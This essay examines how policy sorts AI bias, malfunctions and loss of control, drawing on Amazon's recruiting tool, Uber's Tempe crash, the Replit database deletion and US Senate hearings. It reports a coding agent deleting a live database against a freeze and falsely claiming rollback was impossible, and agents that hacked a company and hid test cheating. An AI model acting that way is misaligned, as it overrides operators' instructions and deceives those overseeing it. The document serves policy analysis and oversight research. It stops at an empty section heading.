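# How AI policy classifies bias, malfunctions and loss of control

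## What are the three kinds of AI failure, and why would a regulator treat them differently?

When artificial intelligence (AI) systems that screen job applicants, drive cars or write software fail, governments have to decide who is responsible for dealing with it. Most of the policy debate concerns three kinds of failure. Bias means that an AI system treats people worse because of a group they belong to; statutes often call this algorithmic discrimination. A malfunction means that a system fails at the task its makers built it for, and an accident is a harmful event that results. Loss of control means that a system acts outside the limits its operators set, though many writers reserve the term for the more alarming case in which nobody has a clear way to regain control.

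Misuse is separate from these three kinds of failure. It means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for instance to write malicious code, and the system may work exactly as intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, lists malicious use separately from malfunctions, but it groups both ordinary unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions. None of its eight sections on risks is about bias.

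Legislators, regulators and the people who run public databases of AI failures sometimes put all three kinds under one heading, such as "AI safety" or "AI incident", and sometimes write separate rules for each. A shared heading may just make filing easier, but it may also determine which failures get investigators and money, and which must be reported.

### Three documented events

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a much-cited case of bias. Jeffrey Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team built programs to score applicants from one to five stars. It made 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. The models learned to mark down graduates of two all-women's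 colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in a women's chess club. They also favoured verbs such as "executed", which male engineers used more often. Amazon knew of the problem by 2015. Its engineers neutralised those particular terms but could not be sure that the models would not use other proxies for sex, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

It is unclear how much harm the tool did. Amazon told Reuters that recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Dastin names no applicant who lost a job because of it. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources said it was shut down partly because its results came back "almost at random".

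The malfunction example is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

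The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, to guard against false alarms, and not to brake hard if that would only soften a collision rather than prevent it. The car was doing 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. The system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, so a definition of malfunction that covered only broken parts would miss the best-known fatal example. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the human operator, who was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

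The third event concerns an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that a "code and action freeze" was in force at the time. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, Lemkin had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change his code, and had found that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

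The agent then generated a message that a rollback would not work. This was false, as Lemkin recovered the data himself. Much of this story relies on his own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. The agent's later explanation that it had panicked is poor evidence, because a language model can generate a plausible account of its conduct whether or not it is true.

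### What separates them

| | Bias | Malfunction | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Members of a group, often unknowingly | Users and bystanders | The operator, then outsiders; at the extreme, everyone |
| What reveals it | A pattern across many decisions | Usually a single event | A single event, if logs exist |
| Must harm come first? | No, but outsiders rarely have the data | Often, because tests miss rare conditions | No, and in the narrow sense waiting is too late |
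| What helps | Testing outcomes by group; new data; dropping the tool | Redesign, backup systems, human supervision | Tight permissions, monitoring, a working off switch |
| Who has the expertise | Discrimination regulators and statisticians | Safety agencies for each industry | Security specialists and AI testing institutes |

An applicant whom Amazon's tool had marked down would have seen at most her own rejection, which wouldn't show whether the word "women's" had lowered her star rating. Only a comparison across many résumés could show that, and Amazon held the résumés. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Dastin that suing an employer over automated hiring could be exceedingly difficult because candidates might never know about the tool. A discrimination regulator that waits for complaints will therefore miss most cases, so it needs the power to demand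 data.

Accident investigators, by contrast, start with a known harm and look for its cause, as they did after Herzberg's death. Crash counts would not have given much warning. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car, and the NTSB describes none in which the software failed to recognise a pedestrian. An engineer who reviewed the design could have spotted beforehand that it did not account for jaywalkers. So even malfunctions can be found before they cause harm, provided that someone with the right training has access to the design.

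Remedies for bias can be harder to check than remedies for malfunctions. Amazon's engineers could remove a term from the calculation and still not know whether the bias had gone. Uber's changes were easier to check. Its software now keeps an object's movement history when it reclassifies the object, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even if a crash is unavoidable. Uber also stopped switching off Volvo's collision-avoidance system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

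After the Replit deletion, Masad announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. All of these alter the agent's surroundings and leave the model unchanged. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, recommends this approach generally. It advises giving a system only the permissions its task requires, and considering every action a tool would enable before granting access to it. This takes computer-security skills that road-safety inspectors and employment lawyers have little reason to possess.

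Regulators may not be able to learn from the worst loss-of-control incidents. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that such incidents might be impossible to detect, attribute or recover from. Regulators would then have to rely on testing before release, and the tests are weak. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence and not an estimate of probability. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to the real world, and the systems studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier, a year before OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

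Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should not demand the same standard of proof for every type of risk, because a risk with a complicated causal chain will look less well supported even when the danger is comparable. They also advise against diverting resources from risks with firmer evidence. These recommendations are hard to reconcile on a fixed budget. Officials have data on discrimination and road deaths and can identify the victims, but they must still decide how much to spend on a hazard whose evidence comes mainly from laboratories.

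### Where the borders blur

Whether the Replit deletion was a loss of control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrow one, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". In February 2026 the report concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, and it classed their unintended behaviour as a reliability problem. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a wider definition, in which humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues compared the European definition with the one in the safety report's previous edition, from 2025, which referred to "no clear path to regaining control". They applied both to a coding system that wiped a production database against instructions, and found that the case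 met the European definition but not the 2025 one, since regaining control had been simple.

A still wider definition, in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), is precise enough for an auditor to apply to a log file. Write *s* for the state of the environment, *a* for the action the agent takes, *A*(*s*) for the set of actions the operator has authorised in that state, and Δ(*s*, *a*) for the change that the action makes in the outside world. Loss of control occurs if at some moment three conditions hold:

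- *a* ∉ *A*(*s*): the operator had not authorised the action;
- Δ(*s*, *a*) ≠ ∅: the action changed something observable;
- no safeguard interrupted the change.

On Lemkin's account, Replit's agent met all three. Neither an attempt blocked by a lock nor a stated intention would count. The definition is practical because it requires no theory about why the agent acted, but it puts a wiped hobby project in the same class as the takeover of a power grid. Stix and colleagues rank events by severity and by how hard they are to stop, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, which means something like human extinction. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, and the loss of Lemkin's database falls far below it.

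The deletion was just as clearly a malfunction, because a coding agent's task includes following its user's instructions and this one didn't. A regulator who treats it as a malfunction will ask how often the product fails to follow instructions and whether customers can recover their data. One who treats it as a small loss of control will ask what else the agent could access, and whether a more capable model with the same permissions could do something irreversible.

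Bias can also be read in two ways. Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, argued that a tool which looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. On that reading, Amazon's models accurately reproduced a skewed record and had no bug. But if the task was to pick the best engineers, the tool failed, and the bias was one symptom of a malfunction. The near-random recommendations favour this second reading, although the marking down of women's colleges is consistent with either.

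### Incidents, hazards and two ways of sorting

Before anyone can sort failures, they have to decide what to count. The most influential definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, for which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set them out. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four harms:

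- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Under this scheme, a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not, is a hazard. The AI Incident Database, however, counts a "near harm event" as an incident (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

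Herzberg's death is an incident under any of these definitions. So is the Replit deletion, if a temporary loss of data counts as damage to property. If a lock had stopped the agent in time, the OECD would call the event a hazard, while the AI Incident Database could still list it as an incident. Amazon's tool is harder to classify. If its rankings led a recruiter to deny even one woman an interview, the tool caused an incident under the third harm; otherwise it was a hazard. No public evidence shows which happened. Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, which matters most for discrimination, where each decision may look trivial by itself.

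Sidhu and colleagues describe two main ways to classify an event once it counts as an incident. Taxonomies of cause record why it happened, and taxonomies of harm record who or what it hurt. A taxonomy of harm would group Herzberg's death with other deaths, whatever the software did, while a taxonomy of cause would group it with other classification errors, including those that hurt nobody. Sidhu and colleagues see no need to choose, because the two kinds of taxonomy serve different purposes and a database can hold both. They worry more about conflicting definitions of "incident", because a legal definition determines who has to report.

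Bias, malfunction and loss of control classify failures in different ways, so they can overlap. Bias is a type of harm, whatever its cause. Malfunction is a type of cause, which may lead to bias, some other harm or no harm at all. Loss of control describes a relation between a system and the people who are supposed to direct it, and it can exist before anyone is hurt. If a faulty filter caused an agent to rank job applicants by sex, against its operator's instructions, the failure would be an example of all three.

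People and software that have to pick a label will therefore choose different ones. In the OECD's incident monitor, the entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) includes an AI-generated rationale that attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse". Lemkin did not intend to harm anyone, although the OECD's notion of use includes unintentional misuse. The rationale also refers to "permanent data loss", which Fortune's account of the recovery contradicts, and it omits the question of control.

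## How did "AI safety" come to cover all three?

For most of the 2010s, the people who studied biased algorithms and the people who worried about uncontrollable machines worked in separate fields. "AI safety" was the second group's term. Albergotti (2024) writes in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, an article for the news site Semafor, that a small circle used it for catastrophes that were still largely theoretical. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the worry about uncontrollable machines to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might dominate people.

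### Accidents, large and small

In 2016 researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave the phrase a more practical meaning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, took accidents as their subject. An accident, for them, was a case in which a designer had some task in mind but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They noted that public discussion often called this topic "AI safety". They sorted accidents by where the design had gone wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

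- The designer sets the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess.
- The objective is right but too expensive to check often. The robot cannot ask the staff about every object before throwing it away.
- The objective is right but the learning goes badly. The robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or applies office habits on a factory floor.

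Amodei and colleagues did not include fairness on the list. They said they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and security, but treated these as other classes of problem. They also saw no need to invoke superintelligent machines, and thought doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Their version of AI safety therefore treated malfunctions and loss of control as differing in degree, and left bias to others.

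The definition didn't require that exclusion. Amazon's engineers had a task in mind, finding good applicants, and their system produced unexpected and at least potentially harmful results. Amodei and colleagues attributed some accidents to "poorly curated training data", a description that fits the ten years of mostly male résumés Amazon used. The boundary seems to reflect a division of labour between researchers more than a difference between kinds of failure.

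*An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* proposed the label "AI accidents" for everything from self-driving car crashes and racist algorithms in the justice system to a superintelligence with a badly specified goal. It was posted in about 2017 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people concerned about extinction. The writer's motive was partly tactical. Officials who would dismiss talk of extinction as science fiction already accepted that accidents happen, and a single scale would put the largest ones on the agenda by default. One commenter objected that the label would attract fewer funny looks only by "conflating and muddling the issues". Another feared that computer science departments would relabel ordinary research as safety to attract money, much as chemists had once relabelled theirs as nanotechnology.

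Researchers who studied deployed systems had a different complaint. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper that had circulated since 2020, Raji and Dobbe (2024) applied three of the five 2016 problems to real cases. For "safe exploration" they chose the Uber crash in Tempe and a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, in which the car's software failed to tell the white side of a truck from the sky. They argued that both products were in effect being tested in public, so engineers should have expected failures, and that the safeguards were what mattered. Uber's managers could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did. The Tesla driver could have braked at any time, but he had come to rely on the automation.

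The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's inattention. Raji and Dobbe overstate the role of Uber's safety culture by calling it the official cause, but their argument still holds because the managers had neglected to check for inattention.

Their other two cases pose a greater challenge to the definition of an accident. Netflix faced a class action for exposing customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. Raji and Dobbe use the case to show that a company may knowingly put its own gain ahead of other people's interests. A harm that the designer foresaw is not an accident in the 2016 sense. The last case is a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. Doctors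 revised lung cancer treatment after a drug trial of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, but Watson's recommendations did not change. No physician trusted the system enough to use it on a real patient.

None of these four cases is about discrimination. Two years later, Roel Dobbe addressed it in a paper of his own, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe 2022). The paper draws on system safety, an engineering discipline with roots in fields such as aviation. In that discipline, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. Dobbe's example is software that predicts crime. Engineers can correct its outputs for bias, but officers will still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and those arrests become training data for the next version. An analyst who examines only the software will miss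 the hazard, so the analysis has to treat the police and their records as part of the system.

Dobbe read the Dutch childcare benefits scandal the same way. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, using algorithms that discriminated by ethnicity and income. Families fell into debt and lost their homes, and there were suicides. Dobbe considered these losses as much a safety engineering problem as a truck crossing a highway, because the designers could have listed a false accusation as an outcome to prevent. This is a more substantial reason for grouping bias with malfunctions than the forum post's tactical one.

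### The summit of 2023

The phrase reached heads of government in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, grouped risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It listed bias as a societal harm, alongside job losses and a degraded information environment. It had no separate group for ordinary malfunctions.

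The summit's agenda was narrower than its background reading. In an introduction for delegates, the UK government said the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control. It said it did not mean to minimise other harms, and pointed to work on them by the OECD, the Council of Europe and others. Delegates still discussed societal questions. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists "AI safety and societal diffusion" as one of four topics they discussed.

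On the summit's first day, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, gave a rival definition at the US embassy in London. A White House (2023) briefing listed "Defining AI Safety" as the first aim of her speech and described risks ranging from catastrophe to bias, discrimination and misinformation. Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk". According to The National (2023), she argued that losing access to healthcare, or going to prison because facial recognition had failed, would "feel existential" to the person affected. She said the same of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs.

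These examples have different causes. The deepfake is misuse, while the false match is a malfunction, and also bias if the software makes more mistakes with some groups than others. Harris grouped them by how serious they are for the victim. President Biden's executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, signed two days earlier, was similarly broad. Wang finds that its heading of safety covers civil rights, lost jobs, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign model training.

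The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had already urged the UK government to adopt an "expansive" definition. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) summarises the institute's scheme, which has four types of harm: accidental, misuse, structural, and "upstream", such as poor working conditions in the supply chain. Accidental harms come from system failures or unexpected behaviour, such as self-driving car crashes and discriminatory hiring algorithms, so Elaine Herzberg's death and Amazon's recruiting tool would share a category. This category is close to the 2016 notion of an accident but does not exclude fairness. Loss of control had no type of its own, though "unexpected behaviour" could include it.

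### How far the concept has moved

Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli, of the University of York, describe all this as concept creep. They take the term from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it to describe how words about harm come to cover more over time. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. Its meaning then expanded vertically, to milder cases such as unintended or one-off acts, and horizontally, to new settings such as offices and the internet.

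They measure movement from safety science, the tradition behind industrial standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems. In that tradition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and the acceptable level varies by industry. Only harm to human health, property or the environment counts. Harm to health mainly means bodily injury and severe psychological damage.

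From that baseline, Fearnley and Habli find horizontal creep in two directions, toward systemic injustice, including algorithmic bias, and toward existential risk, including loss of control. Vertical creep has brought in milder damage to health, such as the anxiety or dependence some people develop after long conversations with chatbots. In one study they cite, mental state worsened for more than a third of the participants who regularly talked to character-based chatbots. They think the main cause of the expansion is the technology, because older machines could not produce such harms, or not on this scale. They decline to say whether the expansion is progress.

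If this baseline is right, only malfunctions that injure people or damage things belong to the original meaning of safety, and both bias and loss of control were added later. But extinction is a harm to human health, so it is odd to call it a new kind of harm when it could be an extreme case of the old kind. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency, which is true of some scenarios but hardly applies to those in which everyone dies. The baseline is also not fully settled, since Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that safety science has other definitions, and Dobbe, who draws on the same tradition, counts discrimination as a hazard.

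### One chapter for all three

The clearest official merger of the three came out of Bletchley, where governments commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio et al., 2024), put faulty products, bias and loss of control under a single heading, "risks from malfunctions". The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025), kept this arrangement, dividing its chapter on malfunctions into reliability, bias and loss of control.

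All three counted as malfunctions because they can arise "even when users have no intention to cause harm". Separate chapters covered malicious use and systemic effects such as unemployment. This is a workable way to organise a long document, but the word "malfunction" fits some of the three better than others.

Reliability fits the category by definition, since it means consistently performing an intended function. Bias fits less easily. The experts defined it as "systematic errors" that favour certain groups or worldviews, and an error implies a correct answer. Yet they found no universally agreed definition of fairness and cited mathematical results suggesting that a system may be unable to satisfy every criterion of fairness at once. They also thought it unclear how to distinguish data that reflect a real difference between groups, such as the prevalence of a disease, from data that perpetuate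 bias. Including "worldviews" in the definition stretched the category further, to cover political leaning, as in a system that gave more conservative answers in the languages of more conservative societies.

Loss of control fits the malfunction category worst, because it can happen without a malfunction. The experts acknowledged that someone might deliberately design a system to undermine human control, in which case the system would be working as intended. They also described a "passive" form, in which people hand over decisions to systems that are too fast or opaque to supervise, perhaps because their competitors are doing so.

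The evidence was also uneven. Bengio et al. listed bias among the harms that were "already well established", whereas loss of control was hypothetical, and they reported broad consensus that existing systems could not cause it. Dobbe stated his complaint in the title of his response to this edition, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

The merger lasted one full edition, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* dropped bias. According to a footnote, the previous edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio explains in his foreword that "extensive consultation" led the team to concentrate on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high. The narrower scope was also meant to complement the work of other bodies, particularly the United Nations' scientific panel on AI,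 which issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the panel's report alongside Bengio's.

This reasoning explains why bias could be dropped, but not why other familiar problems stayed. Invented legal citations and faulty code are at least as well documented as bias, and both remain. The use of AI for scams and fake intimate images also remains, although the report describes the evidence of harm from AI-generated media as robust. Bias itself still appears in the 2026 edition, where a table of reliability failures includes "inaccurate and biased medical information" as an example of hallucination.

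| | Bias | Malfunction | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Separate field | Accident | Accident, at the extreme |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | Accidental harm | Accidental harm | No type of its own |
| UK government, 2023 | Societal harm | No group of its own | Its own group |
| Bengio, 2025 | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Out of scope | Malfunction | Malfunction |

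### The argument over the name

When Albergotti wrote his article in March 2024, a committee that advises the White House on AI was holding a panel discussion on what "AI safety" should include. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction for well over a decade, told him that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to lend fairly are different projects and need different names. He said most people in the field of AI bias were scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for the work against it in order to kill that work. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, said more mildly that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

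Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, gave Albergotti the opposite history. She said academic researchers were the first to define the safety of algorithms, followed by trust and safety teams at technology companies, and that their definition had always been broad. Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed) came later, she said, and tried to narrow the field to technical questions about future systems. Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had already written in *Science* that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. Their claim is about what safety should include, so it could be right even if the narrow meaning came first.

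Most of the evidence on the history of the phrase "AI safety" contradicts Nelson. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used it to mean accident risk and treated fairness separately, and Albergotti remembers two fields whose members barely considered them related. Nelson has a better case about 2023, when the British hosts did leave bias off the summit's main agenda. But the narrowing was incomplete. Fearnley and Habli quote a 2024 document from the British institute that includes biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety.

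Yudkowsky's suspicion doesn't match the record very well either. The forum post of about 2017 that called for racist algorithms and rogue superintelligence to share a name was meant to get extinction risk a hearing. Some of those most concerned with present harms also opposed the broad term. Chen (2023) wrote *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* for the research group Data & Society's side of the debate. Chen called Harris's speech smart politics but feared that campaigners who accepted the “safety” label would get audits and standards while surveillance of workers continued.

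Wang's explanation for why the phrase survives so much disagreement is that AI safety is a "boundary object", sociologists' term for something that lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. He gives two American examples. Safety in Nelson's *Blueprint*, he writes, includes preventing discrimination, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, used the word mainly for mass casualties and very large financial losses. An AI model could therefore be safe in either sense but unsafe in the other.

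## How do hearings and bills in the US Congress sort AI harms?

Members of Congress have often discussed several kinds of AI failure in a single hearing. A bill has to be more exact, because its definitions determine which events a company must test for or report. The hearings described here are only examples, since measuring how Congress as a whole divides its attention would require classifying a large sample of transcripts.

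### Many harms and a few general remedies, 2023

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired it, began by playing a clone of his voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. The statement, which Hendrix (2023) reproduced in *Transcript*, deplored the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and "the deepening of societal inequalities". A memo by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) lists intellectual property and job losses among the committee's other concerns.

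Altman proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. Either proposal would have used a single check for every kind of harm. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and said companies should have to test high-risk systems for bias.

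A licence that depended on capability would have missed Amazon's recruiting tool, which was a collection of modest models, whereas Montgomery's rule for high-risk uses would probably have covered it because it was used for hiring. That rule would have been less likely to cover Replit's agent, since few people would have listed work on a small software project as a high-risk use.

The same subcommittee turned to more powerful systems on 25 July. Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) lists the witnesses as Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's most specific warning was about misuse. He said that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks, and he recommended a testing and auditing regime for new models. Bengio worried about both misuse and loss of control,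 and wanted governments to limit access to powerful systems and fund research on defences.

Russell proposed a kill switch for one kind of failure and a power to recall systems that was meant to cover nearly all of them. Operators would have to use the kill switch if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. The recall power would apply to any system that broke the rules, whether by defaming someone or by helping terrorists make a biological weapon.

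The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) found "bipartisan unanimity" on regulating AI at the July hearing, but the members did not settle on a short list of problems. Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023) lists children's safety, national security, effects on workers, competition and intellectual property among the topics when the subcommittee met again on 12 September.

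### Hearings on attacks and rogue agents, 2025 and 2026

Two later hearings in the House of Representatives were mainly about cybersecurity. Testimony for the first, in December 2025, described how Google's staff constantly attack the company's Gemini models to find weaknesses (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). The second, on 4 June 2026, covered both attackers' and defenders' use of AI, according to Pillsbury's *Unpacking the House Homeland Security Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing*. One witness statement described a suspected Chinese-linked group that had used AI agents against Asian technology firms (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A human attacker directed the agents, so this was misuse, and better security was a suitable remedy.

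The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 shifted attention in Congress. By September, senators of both parties were demanding information from OpenAI, ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). On 30 September, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing titled "Rogue AI".

Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, testified that about 700 agents took part in compromising Hugging Face, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). He said the agents had found ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test and spent days trying to conceal the cheating. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

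Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed remedies for this sort of behaviour. Hobbhahn wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development, and companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Kokotajlo wanted developers to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they use to control their models. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* gives the fullest account of these proposals. Kokotajlo explained the urgency in his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026). He put the chance that companies will have automated all AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%, and expected human supervision to weaken as they do.

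Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, described a different kind of case, in which an attacker used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system rapidly tried thousands of password combinations but failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette recommended better information-sharing and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. Despite the hearing's title, nothing in this case suggests that the AI had gone rogue. Hobbhahn's researchers, who would look for models that deceive their makers, might not detect a customer using a model for this kind of attack.

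Hawley preferred liability, which can apply to a wider range of failures. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his planned bill, which would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Criminal penalties for hacking would apply to companies or to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. The bill sorts harms by who is at fault, so a court would not have to decide whether an agent had malfunctioned or escaped control.

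Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out that the criminal part is difficult because hacking laws often require prosecutors to prove intent and were written with human offenders in mind. He recommended strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested letting victims sue under the federal hacking statute. Strict liability would suit fatal accidents and the right to sue would suit the Hugging Face intrusion, but neither would do much for a rejected job applicant.

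Several senators thought restrictions might help China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared the worry. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls its internet would allow rogue agents into its economy. They disagreed about rules that slow down the most capable models. Their disagreement has little bearing on whether employers should test hiring software for bias or whether companies should report incidents.

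### One list of adverse incidents

At the September hearing Blumenthal urged support for a bill that he and Hawley had introduced a year earlier, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Its central term is "adverse AI incident", which means an incident that involves any of the following:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that an adversary of the United States will use the system as a weapon;
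- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- scheming, which means deceiving designers or operators;
- an attempt at any of these.

The list mixes kinds of harm, such as damage to labour markets, with kinds of behaviour, such as scheming. Its fourth item also has a drafting problem, because the word "and", read literally, means an event has to erode civil liberties, competition and labour markets all at once. Bias has no entry of its own, and it is unclear whether the fourth item covers it, because American lawyers usually treat discrimination as a matter of civil rights and use "civil liberties" for freedoms such as speech and privacy.

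The bill's definition of loss of control is one of the widest in circulation. It has seven alternative forms, and a system needs to meet only one. One form is behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming", which Replit's agent did by Lemkin's account. Another is pursuing goals that differ from those its designers intended. Amazon's recruiting tool arguably meets this one, because it marked down graduates of women's colleges and nobody has suggested that its engineers intended that. Under the bill, that bias would then count as a loss of control.

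The remedy is much narrower than the list. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training produces). Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The tests would have to be at least as demanding as real attempts to jailbreak a model, or trick it into ignoring its restrictions.

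Testers can try to provoke scheming or check whether a model would help an enemy build a weapon. They cannot observe an eroded labour market in the same way, because it depends on what thousands of employers do with a model after its release. The department would still have to assess threats to labour markets and civil liberties in an annually updated plan for Congress. Amazon's tool would have been far too small to fall under the programme.

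Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee the same day. The tracking site wtfvote.us lists that referral as the latest action.

### Bills that separate safety from security

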